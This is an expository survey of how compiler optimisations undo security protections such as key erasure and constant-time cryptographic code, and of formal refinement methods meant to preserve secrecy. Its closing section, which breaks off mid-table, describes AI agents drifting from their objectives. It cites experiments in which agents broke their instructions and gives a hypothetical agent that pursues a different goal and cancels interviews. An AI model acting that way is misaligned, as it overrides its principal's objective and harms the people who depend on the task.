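A program that has finished with a secret key should erase it. Otherwise the key stays in memory, where an attacker may find it through a flaw elsewhere in the program. In simplified C, the code might look like this:

```c
void process(void) {
    int key = read_key();
    use(key);
    key = 0;              // erase the key
}
```

Nothing reads `key` after the last line, so that line cannot affect the program's results. Compiler writers call it a dead store, and an optimisation called dead-store elimination removes it:

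```c
void process(void) {
    int key = read_key();
    use(key);
}
```

The new version gives the same results with one fewer instruction, but it leaves the key in memory. GCC, a widely used C compiler, makes this change by default when optimisation is on.

Erasure requires that any two executions leave the memory that held the key looking the same once the function has returned, whatever the key was. This requirement contains only "for all" quantifiers, so removing executions cannot break it. The compiler breaks it because the C standard does not count leftover memory as part of a program's behaviour.

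D'Silva and colleagues give another example, in which a program loads a secret only if it is running with special privileges:

```c
secret = 0;
if (privileged) secret = 0xFBADC0DE;
```

If the program usually has those privileges, a compiler can save time by loading the secret first and removing it when necessary:

```c
secret = 0xFBADC0DE;
if (!privileged) secret = 0;
```

Both versions end with the same value, but the second briefly holds the secret in memory even without the privileges, much as the malicious airlock briefly had both doors open.

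Programmers and compiler developers have long argued about who is at fault. In one bug report that D'Silva and colleagues cite, a GCC developer replied that the compiler only tries to preserve the meaning of C as the standard defines it. In *Silent Bugs Matter*, Xu, Lu and colleagues write more generally that compiler developers expect users to know the language's rules, while users may assume that secure source code stays secure.

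### Which erasures survive

Programmers have invented many tricks to stop compilers from removing an erasure. *Binsec/Rel* (Daniel, Bardin and Rezk, 2022) tested 17 erasing functions with five versions each of the C compilers GCC and Clang, using various optimisation settings, for a total of 1,156 compiled programs. The paper's tool examines the machine code. It represents two executions with different secrets as logical formulas, then uses a solver to check whether an observer could tell them apart. If the input has a fixed size, so that every loop ends, the tool can often cover all the paths through a program and prove that there is no leak.

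Several of the tricks use the C keyword `volatile`, which marks a value that may change at any time, so the compiler must carry out every read and write of it. The results were mixed for GCC at -O2 and -O3, its two higher standard optimisation levels.

| Method of erasing | Did the erasure survive? |
|---|---|
| Simple loop, or the standard function `memset` | no |
| `memset` called through a volatile function pointer | no |
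| `memset` on data marked volatile | no |
| Loop over data marked volatile | yes |
| Memory barrier | yes |
| `explicit_bzero` or `memset_s` | yes |

Calling the erasing function through a volatile pointer, a method used in OpenSSL, erased the original data but left a copy of secret data on the stack. GCC kept the call because it could not determine which function the pointer would refer to, but it added code before the call that saved a register containing secret data to the stack. Marking the data itself as volatile failed with `memset` because passing the data to it discards the volatile qualifier.

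A memory barrier is an instruction to the compiler to assume that something may read the memory at that point. All four barriers passed every test, but Daniel and colleagues warn that the simplest one is unreliable, because an earlier bug report shows Clang removing an erasure before it. Turning off dead-store elimination made every sample safe in the four newer Clang versions. It wasn't always enough in GCC, which could still delete a whole loop or leave a copy on the stack.

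### Code that stops being constant-time

TENEX leaked passwords because it stopped checking at the first wrong character. Cryptographers avoid such leaks by writing constant-time code, in which secrets do not affect which branches the program takes or which memory addresses it uses. Despite the name, the running time may still vary for other reasons, such as the length of a public message.

Suppose a program must return x if a secret bit is 1 and y if it is 0. The obvious code, "if (bit) return x; else return y;", branches on the secret. A constant-time version uses a mask instead:

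```c
mask = create_bitmask(bit);      // all ones if bit is 1, all zeros if it is 0
return (x & mask) | (y & ~mask);
```

A secret bit of 1 gives the mask 1111. If x is 1100 and y is 1010 in binary, the first half of the expression is 1100, the second half is 0000, and the result is x. With a secret bit of 0, the halves are 0000 and 1010, and the result is y. The processor carries out the same operations either way.

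But the two programs return the same values, so a compiler may replace the second with the first. *Breaking Bad* (Schneider, Lain et al., 2024) traces how this happens in LLVM, the framework Clang is built on. One optimisation pass detects that the mask arithmetic chooses between two values and replaces it with a single "select" instruction in LLVM's internal language. A later stage translates "select" for a particular processor. On common desktop processors this is often a conditional move, which takes the same time whatever the bit is, but on some others it is a branch.

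A conditional move can leak a secret too. When LLVM compiled the cryptographic library BearSSL, it used one to choose between the addresses of two values, so the program read only the chosen value. An attacker who can observe which part of memory the program reads can learn the secret.

Several optimisations can break the same piece of code. Geimer and Maurice (2025), in *Fun with flags*, studied a loop in BearSSL's code for RSA, a widely used encryption and signature method. The loop retrieves an entry from a secret position in a table. To hide the position, it reads every entry and uses a mask to discard all but one. In simplified form:

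```c
for (u = 1; u < n; u++) {
    mask = -EQ(u, secret);       // all ones only if u equals secret
    for (v = 1; v < len; v++)
        result[v] |= mask & table[u][v];
}
```

The mask doesn't change during the inner loop, so Clang 18 tested it once, before the loop, and skipped the loop whenever the mask was zero. The program then read only the secret entry. Geimer and Maurice turned off this optimisation, but a second one, which processes several numbers at once, introduced another branch. When they turned that off too, a third replaced a conditional move with a branch because this might save a read from memory. The code became constant-time only with all three turned off. In similar BearSSL code for elliptic-curve signatures, two other optimisations happened to restore the masks and undo part of the damage.

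### How often compilers break constant-time code

Schneider and colleagues ran the largest of these studies. They tried to compile eight cryptographic libraries for six types of processor, using nine versions of GCC, 14 of LLVM and seven optimisation levels. Of 6,608 planned programs, 5,716 compiled. They ran the programs in an emulator with different secret keys but the same random numbers, and recorded every branch and memory address, so any difference between runs had to come from the key. They tried to filter out leaks already in the source code so that only those introduced by the compiler remained.

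Of the programs examined, 429 (7.5%) had a secret-dependent branch and 368 (6.4%) had a secret-dependent memory access. Some had both. The leaks came from five of the eight libraries.

| Library | Leaks flagged |
|---|---|
| HACL* | 7,109 |
| Botan | 5,499 |
| BearSSL | 507 |
| BoringSSL | 224 |
| Libsodium | 2 |
| MbedTLS, OpenSSL and WolfSSL | 0 |

The percentages are more informative than the totals, because one faulty pattern can appear more than a hundred times in a single program. The zeros are limited evidence that a library has no leaks, because the study did not cover code protected by blinding, which randomises the computation. MbedTLS, OpenSSL and WolfSSL blind their RSA code and some of their elliptic-curve code. The most striking result is for HACL*, because its developers had formally verified that the source code was free of such leaks.

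Schneider and colleagues did not assess whether an attacker could exploit each leak. They may also have missed some, since they recorded only eight runs for each test. Leaks were more common on less popular processors, and turning off optimisation reduced them but did not eliminate them. Just moving part of the mask calculation into its own function created a leak in one routine that had been safe with every compiler tested.

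Older compilers introduced fewer leaks in Schneider and colleagues' study. Daniel and colleagues had found no steady trend across 4,148 combinations of small functions, compilers and settings. Clang 3.9, for example, removed the constant-time property of a sorting function, but Clang 7.1 preserved it. The two results are compatible because the newest Clang version in Daniel and colleagues' Binsec/Rel experiments was 11, and Schneider and colleagues saw leaks jump from LLVM 12 onwards, when LLVM began to simplify masks more aggressively.

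Optimisation isn't always harmful. In the Binsec/Rel experiments, GCC at its high -O3 setting preserved constant time in every constant-time example, but with optimisation turned off it broke some of the sorting functions. It also made some unsafe programs safe by replacing branches with conditional instructions. A rule such as "use an old compiler" or "turn off optimisation" is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular program will leak.

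Later work has confirmed the problem. *Do Compilers Break Constant-time Guarantees?* (2025) covered six widely used compilers and found that apparently constant-time source code only sometimes compiles to constant-time machine code. Geimer and Maurice also found a few more leaks with LLVM 18 than with LLVM 12 in the programs they tested.

### Switching off the dangerous optimisations

Turning off all optimisation is the bluntest repair. D'Silva and colleagues cite a roughly fivefold slowdown, and Schneider and colleagues still found some leaks in unoptimised programs. Geimer and Maurice turned off only the optimisations they had identified as dangerous, three in LLVM and three in GCC. This removed every compiler-introduced leak from their constant-time test programs. BearSSL ran about 3.3% slower with LLVM and 0.4% slower with GCC, differences small enough to be noise. Disabling only selected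 optimisations requires no source code changes, but others may cause leaks that these tests missed, and a new compiler version may add more.

*obliv-clang* (2026) turns off the optimisations that its developers judged unsafe, then checks the machine code for leaks and recompiles without optimisation if it finds one. Its developers acknowledge that this may slow programs down and that they may have overlooked an unsafe optimisation. *DALC-CT* (2026) also argues for checking the compiled program, because any later transformation can undo a guarantee about the source code.

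Another approach is to let programmers mark the sensitive operations. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) presents `__builtin_ct_select`, a function that chooses between two values. LLVM has to keep the choice constant-time through every stage of compilation, using a conditional move where the processor has one and mask arithmetic where it doesn't. In early tests, the function preserved constant time at every optimisation level, with little slowdown for most operations. However, programmers have to rewrite their code to use it, and it covers only selection.

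LLVM's developers have been slow to accept such a function and never adopted a similar one from 2018. In November 2025 Friedman (2025), reviewing *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection*, was "still generally skeptical of this approach". The new function was still under review in May 2026, when Alexandre (2026) posted a revised version for one family of processors, *Native ct.select support for ARM64*. *FreeSBee* (2026), a separate system for producing constant-time programs, cites evidence that handwritten tricks no longer work reliably because compilers analyse code ever more deeply.

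### Making a protection count as behaviour

Compilers remove a protection when it has no effect on anything they must preserve. *Secure Optimization Through Opaque Observations* (Vu, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds to what the compiler must preserve. The programmer marks a point in the program and the values that must exist there. In the example of the erased key, the programmer would add an observation of `key` after the line `key = 0`. The compiler could then no longer remove the store as dead, because something appears to use its result.

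The observation must also be opaque, meaning that the compiler cannot determine what it does with the value. Otherwise, the compiler could remove an observation that does nothing, and then remove the store. Opacity also lets later code depend on the observation's result, which fixes the order of the steps but leaves the compiler free to reorder the code around them. Vu and colleagues implemented this in LLVM with almost no changes to individual optimisations, so it should also work with future ones. They designed it as a faster alternative to volatile operations, which can be too slow for protections with many small steps.

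However, the programmer has to know what to observe. An observation that `key` is zero does not cover a copy the compiler has saved on the stack. The volatile function pointer failed because of such a copy. The formal guarantee also assumes a sequential, deterministic program with no undefined behaviour.

### Checking each compilation

It may be easier to check a compiler's output each time than to prove that the compiler is always safe. GCC and LLVM have millions of lines of code, which makes a complete proof impractical. In *Witnessing Secure Compilation*, Namjoshi and Tabajara (2019) propose that the compiler produce a security witness with each transformation. The witness is a relation between the states of the original and transformed programs, which a separate, much simpler program can check.

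For a requirement on pairs of executions, such as that the final memory must not depend on a secret, the checker uses two copies of the old program and two of the new one. To rule out new leaks, the witness must show that if two runs of the new program violate the requirement, two runs of the old program with the same inputs already did so for the same reason.

In one example, a program reads a secret x, sets y to 42 and z to y − 41, and then multiplies x by z − 1. Since z is always 1, x always ends up as 0, so the compiler can shorten the program to "z = 1" and "x = 0". The witness matches equal states of the two programs and records that y is 42 and z is 1 at the relevant points. A solver can check the witness one step at a time.

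If dead-store elimination has removed the only code that erases a key, no valid witness exists, because two runs of the optimised program with different keys end with different memory, while the corresponding runs of the original end with the same memory. Requirements that contain "there exists" also need a relation showing that the optimised program can still match every step of the original.

Without help from the compiler, checking whether dead-store elimination has introduced a leak can be very hard. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) proved that no algorithm can always decide this. Even for programs with finitely many states, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which means that all known algorithms can take impractically long. Checking that the same change preserves the program's results takes only polynomial time. Deng and Namjoshi therefore designed a cautious version of the optimisation that removes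 a store only if a quick analysis shows that this is safe, so it keeps some stores that it could safely have removed.

### Compilers proved to preserve constant time

The strongest repair is a compiler proven to always turn constant-time source code into constant-time machine code. Researchers have extended CompCert, a formally verified C compiler, with such a proof. According to *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2025), that work adapted 17 of CompCert's 20 passes but assumed that programs are deterministic. Conoly and colleagues removed this assumption for a compiler from Bedrock2, a small C-like language, to RISC-V machine code.

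They first add leakage to the semantics, the formal definition of what a program does. As a program runs, it builds up a leakage trace, a list of every memory address it uses and the outcome of every branch. The values it reads and writes are not on the list. For example, a function that swaps the values stored at addresses a and b reads both and then writes both, so its leakage trace is

k = [a, b, a, b].

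The trace is the same whatever the stored values are. In general, a deterministic program is constant-time if there is a single function f such that, in every execution,

k = f(public inputs).

The function f must be the same for all secrets. If each secret could have its own f, the condition would not protect the secret, because f could return it. This definition avoids comparing executions directly. No single list of permitted executions can express observational determinism, but once f is fixed, "k = f(public inputs)" is a requirement that each execution meets or fails on its own.

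The definition can also allow specific leaks. In another example, a login program looks up the stored password for a public username and branches on whether it matches the one the user typed. Its leakage trace cannot depend on the username alone, because the branch reveals whether the login succeeded. The program meets a weaker requirement, in which f may depend only on the username and on whether the two passwords match.

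Nondeterminism causes another problem. Suppose a program creates a temporary array and swaps its two entries. The source code does not specify where in memory the array goes, so the leakage trace depends on the address the compiler chooses. A compiler could even derive this address from a secret key and still have an ordinary correctness proof.

Conoly and colleagues therefore restrict what the choice may depend on. They introduce an unknown function A, called an oracle, which picks each new address from the leakage trace so far:

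address = A(k).

The compiler can choose addresses by any method A that uses only information that has already leaked. McIver and Morgan found this kind of restriction missing from the standard models of programs. A program is constant-time if its leakage trace depends only on A and the public inputs.

In their first attempt, Conoly and colleagues did not record the chosen addresses in the leakage trace, so if a program created two arrays in a row, the oracle received the same trace both times and had to give both arrays the same address. Some choices must remain unrestricted. The initial contents of a new array may depend on anything, including a key that an earlier function left behind, so the programmer must ensure that the program does not leak them.

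Conoly and colleagues proved that every phase of the compiler preserves constant time, and combined this with proofs about particular cryptographic routines. A computer checked the result, which applies directly to the machine code, so users don't have to trust the compiler. But the result covers only programs that terminate, and it doesn't cover the processor. If a processor takes longer to multiply some numbers than others, for example, a program can leak a secret through its running time even if no address or branch depends on that secret.

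Schneider and colleagues found that cryptographic libraries rarely use proved compilers, because these compilers support fewer processors and produce slower code than GCC and LLVM.

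## Refinement rules that preserve more than the specification

A compiler that provably preserves constant time protects one property of programs in one language. More general repairs change how refinement works. A designer can fully specify everything an observer could see, allow only certain refinement steps, define refinement differently, or write the security property into the thing being refined. Each approach requires someone to first name the property to protect or say what an observer can see, and the guarantee covers nothing else.

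### Leaving nothing visible open

Roscoe thought that a specification with insecure refinements was already insecure. *Non-interference through determinism*, which he wrote with Woodcock and Wulf, rules out such specifications by requiring that the system look deterministic to the low-level user, whatever the high-level user does. In Ryan's shared machine, for example, a high-level user performs h₁ or h₂, and the machine then offers the low-level user l₁ or l₂. To meet the condition, the designer must settle this choice without using the high-level action, perhaps by always offering l₁. An implementer then can't make the offer depend on the action, because only one offer is left. A model checker can test the condition efficiently, and a system that meets it will still meet it after any later refinement.

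Mantel (2001) objects in *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement* that the condition severely limits what a designer can specify and rules out common forms of parallelism. Suppose two low-level processes each print a line, and the specification leaves the order open. A low-level user may see either order, so the specification violates the condition even if neither process has access to a secret.

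The small operating-system kernel seL4 provides a practical example of this type of requirement. It can divide a computer into partitions and control which partition may send information to which. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, proved that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code enforce such a policy. They proved the property for an abstract specification of 4,970 lines, then used an existing proof, which had taken about 25 person-years, that the C code refines this specification. They estimate that working on the specification took about a tenth of the effort of working on the code directly, which was possible only because refinement preserves the property.

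The property, nonleakage, compares two states, s and t. Suppose they look the same to a partition p, to the scheduler, and to every partition that may send information to p. The system then takes n steps from each state. Nonleakage requires that

every state it can reach from s look the same to p as every state it can reach from t.

Refinement can only remove states to be compared, so it cannot break this requirement. But the requirement also applies when s and t are the same state, so any two outcomes of the same n steps from that state must look the same to p. The specification therefore cannot leave open anything visible to a partition.

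Murray and colleagues had to deal with each source of unpredictability in an operating system. They added a scheduler that runs the partitions in a fixed order for fixed lengths of time. Within a partition, the choice of the next thread depends only on that partition's own state. Interrupts, the signals devices send when they need a response, arrive at unpredictable times, so the model takes their arrival times from an infinite list fixed in advance, and the proof covers every such list. The two executions being compared use the same list, so the timing of interrupts cannot make them differ. Conoly and colleagues' oracle for memory addresses serves a similar purpose.

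A subtler problem was that some long system calls pause to check for interrupts, and the number of pauses depends on the caller's data. In the model, this number affects the position in the list, which every partition is allowed to observe. Murray and colleagues therefore treated everything a partition does between two timer ticks as a single step. This is realistic, because no other partition can observe the position until it next runs.

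The proof required no corrections to the kernel's code, but it restricts how people can use the kernel. Partitions must poll devices instead of receiving interrupts from them. Devices cannot access memory directly. Nobody may destroy a communication channel between partitions, because doing so would send a signal in both directions. The proof also leaves out fine-grained timing. For example, a partition can overrun its time slot by making a system call just before the slot ends, and the next partition may notice the delay.

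### Restricting the permitted steps

Mantel restricted the refinement steps instead of the specification so that designers could keep some visible choices open. In Mantel's example, a system has two low-level events, l₁ and l₂, and one high-level event, h. Each can happen at most once, in any order, so the low-level events reveal nothing about h. A designer then decides that l₂ may happen only after l₁ or h. This is a valid refinement, but a low-level user who sees l₂ first now knows that h has happened.

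The security proof for the original system contains the information needed to prevent this. It groups states that the low-level user cannot distinguish, such as the initial state and the state after h. It then shows that every high-level event keeps the system in the same group, and that all states in a group allow the same low-level events, with indistinguishable results. The designer's decision violates the requirement about low-level events, because l₂ is now impossible in the initial state but still possible after h.

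Mantel defines two refinement operators that adjust such a decision automatically. One removes the low-level event from every state in the group. The other removes it only if the designer has asked to remove it from every state in the group.

| Events so far | l₂ possible under the designer's rule? | After removing more | After removing less |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | no | yes |
| h | yes | no | yes |
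| l₁ | yes | yes | yes |
| l₁ and h | yes | yes | yes |

In both adjusted systems, whether l₂ is possible no longer depends on h. A designer can remove high-level events freely, without any such adjustment. The operators preserve security by construction, so nobody has to prove it again after each step.

With these operators, designers may not get the system they asked for. In this example, the designer wanted l₂ to be possible after h but not at the start. One operator makes it impossible in both states, and the other makes it possible in both. Santen, Heisel and Pfitzmann (2002), in *Confidentiality-Preserving Refinement is Compositional*, warn that such changes are hard to predict and may be hard to implement. Mantel proved that the operators change no more than necessary, but only for security proofs that treat as few states as possible as equivalent. A refinement can break this condition,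 and Mantel left open how to restore it efficiently. If the system has several observers, the operators must account for all of them at once, because an adjustment for one can create a leak to another.

Bossi, Focardi and colleagues take a similar approach in *Refinement Operators and Information Flow Security*, for systems in which an observer can interact with the system at every step. One example is a memory cell that holds a single secret bit. High-level users can read and write it, while low-level users can only write. A developer decides that low-level users should only be able to reset the cell to 0, and sees no need to allow a reset when the cell already contains 0.

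| Cell contains | Low-level reset in the developer's version | Low-level reset in a safe version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | refused | accepted |
| 1 | accepted | accepted |

In the developer's version, a low-level user can learn the bit by trying to reset it. Bossi and colleagues rule out this version by requiring that any two states that look the same to low-level users before a refinement still look the same afterwards. The safe version accepts a pointless reset to keep the two states indistinguishable.

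These rules mostly concern the removal of behaviours, but most refinements also add detail. Zhao, Sanán and colleagues handled added detail in *Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels* (2017), which specifies ARINC 653, the aircraft standard that Sun and colleagues also studied. The top level of their specification describes partitions and how they communicate, and the next level adds the processes inside each partition. At the lower level, they had to prove the security conditions only for the new events and the new parts of the state. During this work and a review of three existing kernels, they found six ways the standard or the kernels could leak information.

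### Keeping track of what an attacker knows

Morgan replaced the definition of refinement itself, as strong observational refinement does for concurrent objects. The new definition, part of Morgan's Shadow semantics, applies to sequential programs with a visible variable v and a hidden variable h. The attacker is the same observer with a debugger as in Morgan's two small programs, but can now also see v between steps.

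Morgan worked out the attacker's other abilities by asking which ordinary programming laws should remain valid. Suppose v and h can each be 0 or 1, and take the program "set v to h, then set v to 0". It always ends with v = 0, so it may seem to keep h secret. But a programmer could extend and refine it as follows:

1. Add the instruction "set v to 0 or 1" at the end.
2. Delete "set v to 0", since the next instruction overwrites v anyway.
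3. Refine "set v to 0 or 1" to "leave v alone", since v is already 0 or 1.

The remaining program, "set v to h", reveals the secret. Each step uses a law that programmers rely on, and a secure refinement must not introduce a leak, so we can keep the laws only if we accept that the original program had already revealed h. We must therefore assume that the attacker can remember earlier values of v. A similar argument shows that we must assume the attacker can see which branch a program takes, so even "if h is 0, do nothing, otherwise do nothing" reveals h. Constant-time programming also forbids branching on secrets.

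Two executions look the same to this attacker if v has had the same sequence of values and the program has followed the same path. The shadow of h, written H, is the set of final values of h across the executions that look like the actual one. A large shadow means the attacker knows little. If H is {0, 1}, the attacker can't tell whether h is 0 or 1, and if H is {0}, the attacker knows h is 0.

An attack, in Morgan's sense, is an attempt to establish that h belongs to some set X. It succeeds if H ⊆ X. An implementation should not allow any attack that could not also have succeeded against the specification. So for every shadow H_I that the implementation can produce, the specification must be able to produce a shadow H_S with

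H_S ⊆ H_I.

If H_I ⊆ X, then H_S ⊆ X too, so the same attack could have succeeded against the specification.

Morgan's first attempt at a definition combined this condition with the ordinary requirement that the specification permit every visible result of the implementation. The definition fails once the program becomes part of a larger one, because later instructions can reveal h, which the attacker otherwise never sees. For example, the definition says that "choose h from {0, 1} unseen" refines "set h to 0", because v is unchanged and {0} ⊆ {0, 1}. But if the next instruction copies h to v, the refined program can end with v = 1, which is impossible in the original.

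Requiring the specification to permit every final value of h as well solves that problem but leaves another. Take two programs that both choose h unseen. One then sets v to h and the other sets v to 1 − h. Considered separately, the possible values of v, the possible values of h and the possible shadows are the same for both. But if the next instruction adds h to v, the program that copied h ends with v equal to 0 or 2, while the other always ends with v equal to 1. The definition therefore has to consider v and h together. With another pair of programs, Morgan shows that it must consider the shadow together with them too. The final rule is:

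for every implementation result (v, h, H_I), the specification has a result (v, h, H_S) with H_S ⊆ H_I.

This rule rejects the basic form of the refinement paradox, in which a programmer replaces an unseen choice with a fixed value.

| Program | Possible results |
|---|---|
| Choose h from {0, 1} unseen | (v, 0, {0, 1}) and (v, 1, {0, 1}) |
| Set h to 0 | (v, 0, {0}) |

"Set h to 0" does not refine "choose h from {0, 1} unseen". It produces the result (v, 0, {0}), so the specification would need a result with the same v, with h = 0, and with a shadow contained in {0}. The specification's only result with that v and h has the shadow {0, 1}. The reverse step is also invalid, because a program that always sets h to 0 has no result with h = 1.

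Programmers can still remove choices that protect nothing. If the attacker doesn't know h, "set v to 0 or 1" can become "set v to 0", which leaves the shadow unchanged, but it can't become "set v to h", which shrinks the shadow to a single value. Or suppose a program openly chooses {0, 1} or {1, 2}, then secretly chooses h from that set. A refinement may always use {0, 1}, because the attacker would have seen which set the program chose anyway. It may also secretly choose h from {0, 1, 2}, which leaves the attacker knowing less, but it can't fix the value of h within either of the original sets.

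The rule even lets a programmer add instructions that publish a fact involving the secret, such as whether the secret bit h equals a hidden coin flip. As in the earlier example with two users, that fact alone reveals nothing about h, so the shadow is unchanged as long as the coin stays hidden. Morgan uses this step to derive cryptographic protocols.

Morgan justifies the final rule in two ways. First, each construct of the programming language preserves it, so a secure refinement of one part of a program is a secure refinement of the whole. Second, the rule is no stricter than it has to be, because whenever it distinguishes two programs, there is a larger program in which the simpler first definition would distinguish them too.

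But a shadow lists possible values without their probabilities. If h is 0 in 99% of the executions that look the same to an attacker, the shadow is still {0, 1}, although an attacker who guesses 0 will almost always be right. The programmer also has to declare which variables are hidden and which steps are indivisible. If the real machine carries out an "unseen" choice in several visible steps, the proof doesn't apply to it.

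Kammüller (2024), in *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework*, adapts the idea to a website that shows the positions of aircraft. Planes make detours around certain secret locations, so anyone who watches a detour on the map can find such a location. In the secure version, the map shows each plane on its normal route, while a hidden variable records the detour. The shadow, here the set of places that might be secret, then doesn't shrink, but the map is sometimes wrong. Aircraft also broadcast their positions by radio, so someone with a receiver could probably still detect the detour. The model doesn't cover this because it only describes what the website displays.

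### Refining programs instead of behaviours

Three of the nine one-bit systems in the earlier example satisfied generalized noninterference, including the original specification. Ordinary refinement removes behaviours from the specification and can remove ones the property depends on. A designer could instead start with the set of those three systems and refine by removing whole systems from it, so every system left would still satisfy the property.

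This is the idea of pop-refinement, where "pop" stands for "predicates over programs". As Coglio (2025), in *Pop-Refinement*, describes it, the initial specification is a condition that a program may or may not meet. Each refinement replaces the condition with a stronger one,

spec₁(p) ⇒ spec₀(p), spec₂(p) ⇒ spec₁(p), and so on,

until only one program p meets it. If spec₀ implies generalized noninterference, so does every later condition. Refinement is still inclusion, but of sets of programs, so it no longer matters that generalized noninterference is not subset-closed.

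Coglio illustrates this with a program that has low-level and high-level inputs and outputs. If the low-level input is 0, every low-level output must be possible, and otherwise the low-level output must be the input plus 1. The high-level output must be at least the sum of the two inputs. The derivation ends with a program like this:

```c
if (low_in == 0) low_out = any_number();
else             low_out = low_in + 1;
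high_out = low_in + high_in;
```

The specification left both outputs partly open. The programmer could settle the high-level output, and chose the exact sum, but the low-level output had to stay random. A program that copied the high-level input to the low-level output would have only one possible low-level output for each secret, so it would not meet the condition. An ordinary specification does not distinguish a choice that the programmer may settle from one that the finished program must keep open.

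The condition can also limit the resources a program uses. In another of Coglio's examples, a program must compute 3x + 2y using at most three operations, each an addition or a doubling. Calculating 3x and 2y separately takes four operations, but x + 2(x + y) takes three. Deciding early to calculate 3x and 2y separately is a valid refinement, but no program can then meet the condition, so the programmer must go back and try another route.

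Pop-refinement requires a formal definition of the target programming language inside a theorem prover, and its guarantees cover only what that definition models. In the example, `any_number()` could return 0 almost every time and still meet the condition. Coglio notes that the language definition could include probabilities, and the specification could then include requirements about them.

### Refining what an attacker can do

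Cryptographers have long used another way to include an attacker in a specification. They describe an ideal system, in which the attacker has only the powers that the designer accepts, and a real one, in which the attacker may have more. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, apply this method to ordinary programs. The real system is acceptable if, for every real attacker A_r, there is an ideal attacker A_i such that

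real system with A_r ≈ ideal system with A_i.

The symbol ≈ means that the two sides behave equivalently, where behaviour includes the system's normal outputs and whatever the attacker reveals.

Suppose the real attacker can read a variable and the ideal attacker can read nothing. If the variable always contains 42, the real system is acceptable, because an ideal attacker can announce "42" without reading anything. If the variable contains a secret bit, the real system is unacceptable, because a real attacker can announce the bit and an ideal attacker cannot. The ideal attacker must be the same for all secrets, like the function f in Conoly and colleagues' definition of constant time, so it would have to announce 0 when the secret is 0 and 1 when it is 1 without seeing the secret.

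Kanniwadi and Myers describe ordinary refinement as the special case that compares only the system's inputs and outputs and leaves out what the attacker learns. In their account, the attacker controls each choice that a specification leaves open.

The method can also express requirements that combine secrecy with protection from tampering. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, Bob may be able to change his own bid but not read Alice's. If an attack sets his bid to Alice's plus 1, he wins at the lowest possible price without seeing either number. To rule this out, the designer uses an ideal attacker who can submit only values he has chosen himself. Such an attacker cannot always outbid Alice by exactly 1, so an auction that allows the attack is unacceptable.

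Kanniwadi and Myers also built a program checker and proved it sound with a proof assistant. If a program passes, attackers can affect or learn from it only where the programmer has explicitly released a secret or accepted untrusted data. Someone still has to check whether those places are safe.

Another limitation for stepwise development is that the checker's guarantee doesn't cover whether programs terminate. Under this weaker form of equivalence, a program that hangs at the start is equivalent to one that outputs 0 and to one that outputs 1, although those two are not equivalent to each other. The relation is therefore not transitive, so even if every step in a chain is valid, the last program may not be equivalent to the first. The usual solution, which Kanniwadi and Myers mention, is to assume that all programs terminate.

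### Combining parts that are secure separately

Large projects also need to refine parts independently, and secrecy makes this difficult. Bossi and colleagues give an example with two memory cells. Low-level users can read the first, but high-level users cannot write to it. High-level users can write to the second, but low-level users cannot read it. Each cell is secure, but a single cell that becomes one type or the other depending on how it is first used is not. If a high-level user writes to it first, low-level users can no longer read it, so they can infer from a failed read that a high-level user has been active. Bossi and colleagues repair this by letting the cell also change type by itself, so that a failed read no longer proves high-level activity.

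Santen, Heisel and Pfitzmann studied the effects of refining one part of a larger system. They define a confidentiality-preserving refinement as one that, first, is valid in the ordinary sense, which can include changing how data is represented. Second, if the specification prevents an adversary from distinguishing two executions, the adversary's observations of the implementation must be equally probable in both. Santen and colleagues proved that this relation is transitive, so engineers can use it step by step. But refining one part securely does not always make the whole system secure.

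Their counterexample is a service that transmits messages. The specification lets an adversary learn only a message's length. The service also sends a constant 0 to another component over an auxiliary channel. The implementation encrypts each message with a random key, lets the adversary see the encrypted message, and sends the key over the auxiliary channel. This is a valid data refinement because the engineer can declare that every key represents 0. The service is secure on its own because the adversary cannot see the auxiliary channel.

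The other component, however, displays whatever arrives on that channel, which is only zeros in the specification but the keys in the implementation. Suppose the message and the key are single bits, and the encrypted message is 1 when they differ. An adversary who sees an encrypted 1 and a key of 0 then knows that the message is 1.

Morgan's final rule would reject this implementation if the auxiliary value were a hidden variable, because the specification permits only 0 for that value. But the rule compares programs whose variables have the same meaning, whereas Santen and colleagues wanted to let engineers change how data is represented.

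They therefore found an extra condition, non-disclosure, that is necessary and sufficient for the larger system to remain secure. Roughly, the adversary's new observations must not let it distinguish executions that the larger specification keeps indistinguishable. In the example, the condition fails because seeing an encrypted 1 with a key of 0 has probability 1/2 if the message is 1 and probability 0 if the message is 0.

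An engineer can check non-disclosure by reusing the existing analysis of the service, but must first find out what the rest of the system exposes. If another component later writes the auxiliary channel's data to a log file that an adversary can read, the engineer has to add the log to the list of things the adversary sees and check non-disclosure again.

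## Goal drift in AI agents described as refinement

An AI agent turns an abstract objective into concrete actions, much as a programmer turns a specification into a program. Most current agents are language models connected to tools such as a calendar, an email account or a code editor. A person or company, the agent's principal, states the objective in ordinary language. The agent splits it into subgoals, chooses a way to reach each one, and acts. Goal drift is a gradual departure from the objective. In most experiments so far, agents drifted by breaking instructions they had received, which a valid refinement never does. The refinement paradox therefore doesn't explain the drift in those experiments, although in both cases a series of reasonable steps can lead to a result that nobody wanted.

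### An objective as a set of permitted behaviours

Let O be the set of all courses of action that the objective permits. Each decision by the agent either rules out some of them or adds a detail that the objective doesn't mention, such as the wording of an email. If the agent only ever narrows its options, its decisions form a chain

O ⊇ O₁ ⊇ O₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Oₙ,

and whatever it finally does is in O. If it also adds detail, the same is true once someone strips the detail away.

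*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (2025) defines refinement in the same way for agents that learn by trial and error and whose objectives are written in a formal language. Its program, AutoSpec, produces only correct refinements. It can fail to find one that exists, but the general problem is undecidable, so any program will sometimes either produce a wrong refinement or miss a correct one.

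The intended properties are what the principal wanted from the agent, whether or not the objective mentions them. Suppose an employer asks an agent to give every job candidate an interview slot. The agent can fail the employer in three ways.

| Failure | In terms of sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the objective | The agent still pursues O but does something outside it | One candidate gets no slot |
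| Replacing the objective | The agent pursues another set, O′, that is not a subset of O | The agent starts minimising the interviewers' hours and cancels interviews |
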